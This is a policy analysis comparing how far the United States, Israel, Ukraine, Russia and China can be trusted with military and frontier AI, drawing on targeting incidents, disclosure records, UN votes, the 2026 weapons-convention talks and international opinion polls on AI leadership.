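| Russia | Very little; much of the evidence comes from Ukraine | Has denied even well-documented failures | Says existing law is enough | Opposed throughout |
| China | Policy papers and tenders, no operational data | No recent war to investigate | Would ban a very narrow class of weapon | Abstained on autonomous weapons |

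### Disclosure and investigation

Most disclosures about military AI are promotional. The Pentagon gave its fullest description of Maven at a supplier's conference, and Israel presented the Gospel as a success. Such statements are still useful because outsiders can compare them with later evidence. But a government can look open by publishing a great deal about its successes while releasing nothing that would count against it.

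Israel has shown that it can investigate a strike quickly. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, and within days the military published its findings and dismissed two officers. Six of the seven were foreigners, mostly from friendly countries whose governments demanded an explanation. The military has published no similar findings about the people whom Lavender wrongly listed.

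No government can hide the shooting down of an airliner, so these cases allow a fairer comparison. Each of the five states has faced one. The United States acknowledged within hours that the USS Vincennes had destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Navy's inquiry later corrected false details in the first official account. Israel accepted responsibility for shooting down a Libyan airliner in 1973, and China apologised for shooting down a Cathay Pacific aircraft in 1954. Ukraine's armed forces denied hitting a Russian airliner in 2001, but the government later conceded it. A Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia still denies responsibility, although the council of the UN's aviation agency found against it in 2025.

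These cases are too few and too spread out to rank states, though Russia's denial stands out. They also show how much one state's candour can vary. Eleven weeks after the Minab strike, no American official had gone further than saying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### Rules that states set for themselves

The United States has published the most detailed rules. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the reviews, so outsiders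 can't tell how strict they are.

The directive is also limited to weapons, so software that recommends targets to people, as Maven does, falls largely outside it. This is a big gap, because the uses of AI that caused the most concern in Gaza and Iran involved this kind of software.

The directive has mattered more for autonomous weapons since Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026, which keeps suppliers' own prohibitions out of AI contracts.

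Israel has described its procedures publicly but has released nothing as specific. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre has said in an interview that AI recommends and a person decides, but such a statement is easier to abandon than a formal order. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

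Publishing a rule exposes a government to criticism. Anyone can read the American directive and object to its waiver. A secret Israeli or Russian order might contain a much larger loophole, or it might be stricter, but outsiders can't hold a government to an order they haven't seen.

### China's military AI

China has published several papers on the subject. In a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, its government called for keeping weapons under human control and urged states, especially the major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. A working paper that it gave to UN experts in 2022 is more precise. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

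1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It learns by itself, so that its abilities can grow beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, which is the natural reading, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not cover an attack drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch. No army would want a weapon with all five features, so China could support the ban without giving anything up.

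Chinese military doctrine is more ambitious. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers describe AI as the next stage after the computer networks that changed war in the 1990s. They expect it to speed up command, coordinate large numbers of uncrewed vehicles and help find weak points in an opponent's forces, which is much the same as what American officers want from Maven.

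*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. The military was buying autonomous vehicles and software for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare, training, command and target recognition. The study estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models.

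The records suggest that China's armed forces want roughly what their American counterparts have, including general-purpose models. But a tender shows only what an army hoped to buy, not whether the product arrived or worked, or how many people would check its output before a strike. Public records also omit secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive weapons.

### Votes at the United Nations

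The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but each vote is recorded. The table uses CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) for 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. The 2023 row shows a committee vote, and the other rows show full Assembly votes. "For or absent" means that a state neither opposed the text nor abstained.

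| Resolution | Total (for, against, abstaining) | United States | Israel | Ukraine | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | For or absent | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | For | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | For or absent | Against | Abstained |
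| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | For or absent | Against | For or absent |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose | Against | Did not oppose |

Overall support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts it at 163 states for the 2026 resolution. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea were opposed, but a year later the United States and Israel had joined them.

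The American reversal followed a change of president. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States had also supported the general resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 its delegation said that the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting, so the objection was to where the process might lead. The talks on autonomous weapons also began as informal meetings and have now reached the drafting of an instrument, so the concern isn't absurd, but the same argument would rule out almost any international discussion. The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

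Several of Russia's neighbours moved the other way. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024, but none of them did in 2025. Poland abstained in both years. Being close to the war evidently doesn't determine how a government votes.

A government may also vote against a resolution whose main idea it supports. Britain and France opposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded human control over such systems, although both have said that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. They may have objected because the resolution tied this demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

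Russia has sponsored its own resolution on AI governance, which a committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution calls for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life, but leaves out military uses. A Russian diplomat said its supporters were countries that want to build their digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. Russia is therefore willing to support general rules for AI, but not rules for the military uses in which its own forces are killing people.

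Support for limits can be just as misleading as opposition, so votes are better evidence of what a government is prepared to say than of what its army will do. The Soviet Union was among the first states to join the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and software would be even harder to inspect than a laboratory because an army can change how a drone selects its targets with an update.

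### The 2026 summit on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, produces voluntary texts on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending supported that text, including Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany and South Korea.

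The A Coruña text contained very modest commitments. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The American directive already contains several of them. The United States refused to sign and Ukraine signed, but neither decision shows whether the country follows these practices. The American and Chinese refusals suggest that neither government thought it would lose much by staying out. Russia's absence means less, because the organisers didn't invite it to the first summit.

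### The November 2026 review conference

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its decisions require consensus. In September 2026 an expert group finished three years of work by adopting its report, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to delegates. Earlier that year, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, quoted Belgium's warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

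Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, to open negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. (Being open to a negotiation is weaker than supporting its result, so the number of firm supporters is presumably lower.)

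*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

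The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who hailed an achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The convention now has a deadline for producing a text, which it lacked before, but half empty seems more accurate because any one government can still block the text in 2028.

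The evidence against Russia is stronger than the evidence against the United States. Løvold names particular words that Russia refused, while JURIST reports more generally that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The United States might have blocked the text alone, but it never had to, and neither did any other state with doubts. Consensus talks record no votes, so a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet and let one less worried about embarrassment object. The Geneva talks therefore left no voting record for China, Israel or Ukraine.

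Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, without Russia and the United States. Other states did this for landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not. When the danger from Russia grew, several of its neighbours left and Ukraine suspended its participation. Similarly, the states most likely to use autonomous weapons might never join a treaty on them, and others might leave when they feel threatened.

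All of this effort has also focused on weapons that choose their own targets. Even if the seven countries had won everything they asked for in Geneva, an officer could still have approved a name from Lavender in 20 seconds, because Lavender suggests targets for a person to approve.

### Competence, restraint and honesty

People who say they trust a state with AI may mean different things. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a widely used model of trust within organisations, separate ability, benevolence and integrity. For states, ability becomes competence and integrity becomes honesty. Restraint is a more useful test than benevolence, because states are seldom benevolent towards each other.

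Competence is the ability to do what one intends. It can be judged by how often mistakes occur, preferably in a random sample of strikes. The Minab strike was partly a failure of competence, because American forces apparently meant to hit a naval base.

A government shows restraint only when it has the means and a reason to go further but chooses not to. The Israeli army stopped bombing junior militants en masse mainly to save munitions, according to one of its officers, so that decision does not demonstrate restraint. The army showed less restraint when it raised the number of civilians that officers could risk in a strike, and better software would not have corrected that.

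A government is honest when what it says matches what it knows. This is hard to test when a government stays silent, so the best evidence comes from statements that outsiders can later check. The Israeli military denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist, but one of its officers had described such a tool in a lecture. President Trump falsely blamed Iranian munitions for the Minab strike, then said he didn't know enough about it. The claim was dishonest only if he knew it was false when he made it.

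A state can do well on one aspect of trust (competence, restraint or honesty) and badly on another. Israel was honest about a loss of restraint when it told The New York Times that it had changed its rules on civilian risk after 7 October. A very competent army with little restraint could be more dangerous than a clumsy one. Combining the three into a single score would hide these differences.

### Failures that stay hidden

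Comparing states by their known failures favours secretive states. Suppose two states each have 100 failures, and one reveals 60 while the other reveals 5. The open state would look twelve times worse, even though both failed equally often. If the secretive state had 400 failures and still revealed 5 per cent, the public would know of 20. That is a third of the open state's 60, although the secretive state failed four times as often.

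Outside investigators can correct for this with a method biologists use to count fish. They search for failures without using the state's list, then check how many of the ones they found were already on it.

| | Open state | Secretive state |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the state revealed | 60 | 5 |
| Failures that investigators found | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, already revealed | 12 | 1 |
| Estimated share revealed | 60% | 5% |
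| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

The estimate is unreliable for the secretive state. If investigators had found two of the failures it revealed instead of one, the estimated total would fall from 100 to 50. The state is also more likely to admit large, public disasters, and investigators are more likely to find them, which makes the state look more open than it is. And a secretive government can keep investigators out altogether. Still, a rough correction is better than treating the count of admissions as a complete record.

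Even a fairly open military can acknowledge far fewer civilian deaths than it caused. The US-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,000. If Airwars is right, the coalition admitted less than a fifth. This comparison is possible because the coalition reviewed allegations one by one and published its conclusions. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Russia's strikes in Syria, because Russia admitted almost nothing.

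Armed forces have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. If an enemy knew that Maven often missed vehicles under netting, it would hide more vehicles that way. This justifies concealing how the software fails, but not how often people die because of it. The reason is also much weaker when a strike happened months ago and destroyed the building it targeted.

Critics can make the problem worse. A government has less reason to admit its next failure if every admission causes a scandal and staying silent has no consequences. It would be better to judge a state separately on how many failures it had and what share of them it disclosed, so that the open state in the example got credit for its 60.

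### A thin record is not a good one

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its lack of any equivalent to Minab or Lavender doesn't show whether its armed forces would use AI carefully or recklessly.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when a force has made few strikes. A force that makes 30 strikes without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, because about one in twenty forces with that rate would get through 30 strikes without a failure by luck. A force with 13 serious failures in 13,000 strikes has a rate of about 0.1 per cent. The first force could therefore be almost a hundred times more dangerous per strike, despite its clean record. If a force has made no strikes, the data don't rule out any failure rate.

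Civilian deaths in these wars differ partly because the fighting conditions differ, so even deaths per strike can't be compared directly. Ukraine is fighting an invader, mostly along a front that many civilians have left. Israel bombed a crowded territory that people could hardly leave, and the United States attacked from a distance at a time of its own choosing. These conditions don't excuse everything, because a state that chooses when to attack has more time to check its targets than one under attack.

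China's use of AI on its own people is fairly strong evidence about its restraint, though poor evidence about its competence in war. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app belonged to a system that combined data about residents and flagged some of them for investigation, for reasons such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The authorities sent some of these people to detention camps. Like Lavender, the system singled people out for behaviour that is usually innocent, and the consequences were severe, though people were detained rather than bombed.

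### From targeting to frontier AI

The best argument for using a state's military record to predict how it would behave with frontier AI is that the people and habits overlap. The officials who decide how to use Maven also buy frontier models, and Maven already contains some. Commanders who bypass warnings for speed in a war may do the same with a more capable model in a crisis. Governments that withhold a report on a school may also withhold one on a dangerous model. War tests these habits under pressure, which a race to build advanced AI would also involve.

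On the other hand, developing frontier AI is a different activity from military targeting. It is done mostly by companies, which are influenced by civilian ministries, courts and markets. Keeping a list of buildings up to date has little to do with training a model safely. The most serious fears about frontier AI, such as a system escaping its makers' control or a government using one to stay in power permanently, have no close parallel in military targeting. Leaders also change. The United States reversed its votes on autonomous weapons within a year, and a lead in AI could last through several presidents.

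The precedent of nuclear weapons mostly supports the sceptics. The United States bombed North Korea and Vietnam very heavily, and the Soviet Union fought brutally in Afghanistan, but neither used nuclear weapons in those wars. Their conduct with ordinary bombs would have been a bad guide to their conduct with nuclear ones, probably because fear of retaliation and a growing taboo applied only to nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet established a comparable taboo for frontier AI, so states may not show the same restraint with it.

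A state's conduct in targeting is weaker evidence of how it would handle frontier AI than of how careful it is in targeting, as an invented example shows. Assume that a state is equally likely to be careful or careless in targeting, and that careless states bypass safety checks in 60 per cent of campaigns and careful ones in 30 per cent. One campaign with bypassed checks then raises the chance that the state is careless in targeting from 50 to 67 per cent. If a state's care in targeting matches its care with frontier AI 70 per cent of the time, the chance that it would be careless with frontier AI rises only from 50 to 57 per cent. Further cases would raise that chance more, but never above 70 per cent.

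That ceiling probably differs between the three kinds of trust. Competence in targeting should transfer worst, because frontier AI needs different skills and staff. Restraint transfers where the use is similar. If a government tracked people's phones to bomb them at home, that is some evidence of how it might use a better surveillance tool, but much weaker evidence of whether it would pause a risky training run. Honesty should transfer best, since a ministry that hides one kind of failure can use the same lawyers, classification rules and press office to hide another. Honesty also matters most for frontier AI, because other countries would have to rely on what a government told them about models they couldn't inspect.

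The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is direct evidence of how the American government treats a frontier model. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for every lawful purpose, and punished Anthropic for refusing. One dispute is a small sample, but it is a better guide to how the government would treat the next such model than anything in the record of targets struck. China's government deals just as directly with DeepSeek and its other AI companies, but no court has made their emails public.

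## Surveys of which countries people trust with AI

Pollsters have asked people around the world which governments they trust to regulate AI, whose AI models they trust, and which country they think is ahead. Most of the detailed results come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation.

### Trust to regulate AI in 2025

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys in 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in late March. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". The table counts "a lot" and "some" as trust.

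| Trust in | Median who trust | Median who don't | Highest trust | Lowest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | India, 89% | Greece, 22% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Nigeria, 72% | Brazil, 26% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, 79% | France, 21% |
| China | 27% | 60% | Nigeria, 79% | Japan, 7% |

A median is the result for the middle country in the ranking, so Greece counts as much as India. The EU may also have had a home advantage, because nine of the 25 countries belong to it. But in the 15 countries that are neither EU members nor the United States, the medians are 53 per cent for the EU, 41 for the United States and 32 for China. The order is the same as for all 25 countries, and the main difference is that the United States and China both score higher.

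In Pew's survey, more people trusted the United States than China with AI in 17 of the 24 countries outside America. China was ahead in Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey and, by a single point, Italy. Nigerians trusted the two equally, and far more than their own government (46 per cent). Pew didn't ask about Russia or Ukraine. It asked only Israelis about Israel, and 72 per cent of them trusted it.

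Some of these opinions came from people who said they knew nothing about AI. In Kenya, 49 per cent of people said they had heard or read nothing at all about it, yet 80 per cent gave an opinion on whether the United States could regulate it, so at least 29 per cent did both. The interviewer had told them that AI learns tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures, so these respondents were unlikely to be thinking about military targeting.

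People surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) mostly seem to have answered according to what they already thought of each country. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with politics and age. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15 per cent of those on the left. In Spain, 54 per cent of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

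The word "effectively" also makes the question mainly about competence, rather than the other two kinds of trust, restraint and honesty. Someone could believe that China's government would control its AI companies very effectively and still fear what it would do with the technology.

### Opinion of China and the United States in 2026

A year later, general opinion had moved sharply towards China. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In most of these countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The reverse was true in only six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea.

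The Iran war began on 28 February, so the interviewing period covered 20 days before the war and 75 days from its start. The published results combine the two, which makes it impossible to isolate the war's effect. Much of the change also came before the war. In 2023, 57 per cent of Canadians viewed the United States favourably and 14 per cent viewed China favourably. By 2025 the two countries were level, and in 2026 China led by 44 to 33, a gap the war may have widened. If any country's interviews straddled 28 February, researchers could compare people questioned just before that date with people questioned just after.

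How much people like a country is also a poor guide to whether they trust it on AI. In 2025 Canadians viewed the United States and China equally favourably, but were about twice as likely to trust the United States to regulate AI (33 per cent against 17). In 2026 people were still more likely to say that the American government respects its people's freedoms than that the Chinese government does, although the gap has shrunk. In Sweden, the share who said this of the United States fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent.

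Pew came closest to asking about military conduct in its foreign policy questions, which covered 17 middle-income countries. A median of 75 per cent said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45 per cent for China. In South Africa, the share who thought China contributes to world peace and stability rose from 47 per cent in 2023 to 64 per cent. But "interference" can mean tariffs or election meddling as well as bombing, and none of these questions mentioned AI.

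Pew asked about regulating AI again in 2026, in a separate report covering 37 countries. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, refers to 12 countries and regions. The two counts could both be right if the other five places were high-income.

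Most of the rise in median trust in China, from 27 per cent in 2025 to 43 per cent in the later survey, probably comes from asking different countries. In the nine middle-income countries included in the 2025 survey, the medians were 50 per cent for the United States, 42 for the EU and 39 for China. Compared with those figures, trust in China rose four points and trust in the United States fell 15. Even this comparison may mislead, because the 2025 survey didn't include the places where The News International reports that China was ahead (Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem), and people there may already have distrusted the United States.

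### Being ahead and being trusted

Public First, a London polling consultancy, asked separately about capability and trust. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Politico published the results on 15 June 2026. GZERO Media (2026) lists the countries, which do not include China, as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

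*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead of the United States. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in all 11. That looks too strong, because Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share at "at least 40%" in Canada, Britain and France. This would be enough for China to come first if many people were unsure, but it needn't be a majority.

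People in the poll trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Japan ranked high even though few people would call it the leader in AI. Its lack of any war since 1945 might have helped, as might its decades of making reliable cars and cameras, but the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

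Trusting a country's models is also different from trusting its government. People deciding whether to give a chatbot their data are judging the product and the company, as well as what the government might make the company do. Most respondents who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### What Americans say about leading

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent thought it somewhat important, and 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. American politicians often treat this leadership as a necessity, which is a stronger view than most respondents held.

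Views in the United States differ widely by party and age. Among Republicans, 54 per cent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The share was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30.

Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. The responses were nearly the reverse of Public First's American results, which Futurism reported.

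| Answer from Americans | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| The two are about equal | 18% | no figure reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

The answer options explain part of the difference. Pew let people say that the two countries were equally advanced. Public First apparently didn't, since its three figures add up to 100 per cent, so people who thought the race was close had to choose one country or say they didn't know.

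That doesn't explain the whole gap between the two polls. If everyone who told Pew "about equal" had chosen the United States instead, along with enough of the unsure to bring that group down to 25 per cent, the share choosing the United States would have risen from 12 to 38 per cent, still 13 points below Public First's figure. To close the remaining gap, about one American in eight would also have had to switch from China to the United States.

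The rest of the difference between the polls could come from the wording or the sample. People may think of the latest gadget or robot when asked which country is "more advanced", but of big American companies when asked about dominance. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, while many commercial pollsters use volunteers from online panels, who may be keener on AI. If Public First did so, this probably wasn't the main reason for the difference, because even among chatbot users in Pew's survey, only 16 per cent put the United States ahead, while 36 per cent chose China. A slow change in opinion is also an unlikely explanation, because the polls were taken so close together. Neither result is strong evidence of what Americans believe, because a third of Pew's sample wasn't sure and the rest seem easily swayed.

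### Opinion on autonomous weapons

Surveys about AI in weapons usually measure whether people think anyone should use a weapon, not which country they would trust with it. The best known is an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, taken in 28 countries around the end of 2020. In it, 62 per cent of respondents opposed the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21 per cent supported it. Majorities were opposed in the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The American, Russian and Israeli governments have since voted against UN resolutions on such weapons, so their votes can't be taken to represent public opinion.

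The campaign that paid for the poll wants a ban, but the question described an autonomous weapon reasonably fairly. The larger problem is that it omitted the reasons a government might give for having one. In a 2016 survey experiment with Americans, Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people were told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Opposition in a general poll may therefore not reliably predict opinion in a crisis.

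The Ipsos question also doesn't cover decision-support software like Maven or Lavender. Someone who opposes a machine that kills by itself may be comfortable with software that lists targets for an officer, or may not have considered how briefly the officer might check each name.

### Trust and trustworthiness

These surveys measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a country's claim to lead or to make rules for others. A government whose voters distrust the United States will find it harder to build public services on American models or accept American rules. More than three-quarters of respondents in Public First's poll thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, which is a problem for any country hoping to lead by having everyone use its AI.

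Polls on AI capability give a reason to be cautious about using public opinion to judge whether a country deserves trust. Anyone can test the leading models, and The Next Web cites Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to a few percentage points on hard tests. Yet people in 11 countries put China ahead, while Americans gave opposite answers to two pollsters in the same month. If the public is this unsure about something researchers can measure, its opinion is unlikely to be a good guide to how a government would behave with a secret model in a crisis. People can also react only to failures they know about, so opinion polls favour governments that hide theirs, as do counts of admitted failures.

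Neither Pew nor Public First tested whether a country's military conduct affects trust in it on AI. The 2025 figures suggest that it isn't the main influence. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, yet it trailed the United States in most of the countries surveyed. Military conduct could still matter indirectly, by changing people's general opinion of a country.

An experiment could better measure why people distrust a country with AI. Pollsters could give a random half of their sample a short, accurate account of the Minab strike, then ask everyone how far they trust the United States to regulate AI, to use it with restraint in war and to admit its mistakes. They could do the same with China's use of predictive policing in Xinjiang. If reading the account lowered trust equally on all three questions, people would probably be expressing a general dislike of the country. A larger fall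 on restraint or honesty would suggest that they had drawn a more specific conclusion from the account.

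## The national security case for leadership by democracies

Polls show which countries people would accept as leaders in AI. The national security case for leadership by democracies depends on other claims, about power and political systems:

1. The most capable AI will give whoever controls it decisive military and economic power.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever any one country decides.
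3. Authoritarian rivals, above all China's government, would use it to repress their own people and coerce others.
4. Democracies have better checks on how their leaders use power.
5. Democracies should therefore lead in frontier AI and deny their rivals the means to catch up.

Someone could accept the first four claims and still reject the fifth, because trying to hold a rival back might fail or make both sides less careful.

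### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published the fullest recent version of the argument, *2028*, in May 2026, three months after it refused the Pentagon's terms. The paper describes two ways the competition could turn out by 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In the second scenario, the gaps remain open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap systems spread through poorer countries.

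The paper's main evidence concerns computing power. It cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It asks the government to stop these practices and to promote American AI abroad.

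Each of these requests would help Anthropic's business, since Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to Claude and distillation copies its product. That is a reason to check the figures against other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The paper also refers to democracies, but every leading company in its first scenario is American, so voters in Japan or Germany would have no say in electing the government that supervised those companies.

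### Earlier versions, and American dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and then rapidly improve itself, and that a state with a lead of a year or two could overwhelm any rival's armed forces. He expected the US government to take charge of developing such AI. He also argued that a lead of two years, rather than two months, would leave room to slow down for safety.

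Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain the advantage in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. In January 2025 he predicted AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes this forecast in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his reply to the 2028 paper, and asks why the date has moved. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that democratic governments and AI companies could also abuse powerful AI, whereas the 2028 paper concentrates on China's government.

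The US government's aim is American dominance, which doesn't depend on democracies having stronger checks on power. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) describes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as calling for denying adversaries advanced compute. Yet the administration later agreed to sell China a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200. The goal of dominance can justify either policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first. Anthropic opposes selling China chips like the H200 at all because it wants China's government to have less compute, regardless of who makes the chips.

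### Whether military AI gives a decisive advantage

Feith, a former National Security Council official, gives two examples of how AI is changing war. Israel struck dozens of Iran's military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the two countries' 12-day war in June 2025. The same month, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used drones launched from inside Russia to attack strategic bombers on the ground.

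Both operations were impressive, but neither was decisive. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again eight months later, and Iran was still hitting American forces in November 2026. Spiderweb succeeded largely because Ukraine had smuggled the drones close to the airfields in lorries. Feith calls the drones autonomous, but President Zelensky said that each of the 117 had its own pilot. Neither operation shows how valuable a lead in frontier models is, since AI-guided drones can run on small models.

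The best reply is that the claim concerns much stronger systems, and that hacking could change first because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs too. Ding answers that the exercise also showed that many of Firefox's systems were fairly well protected, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

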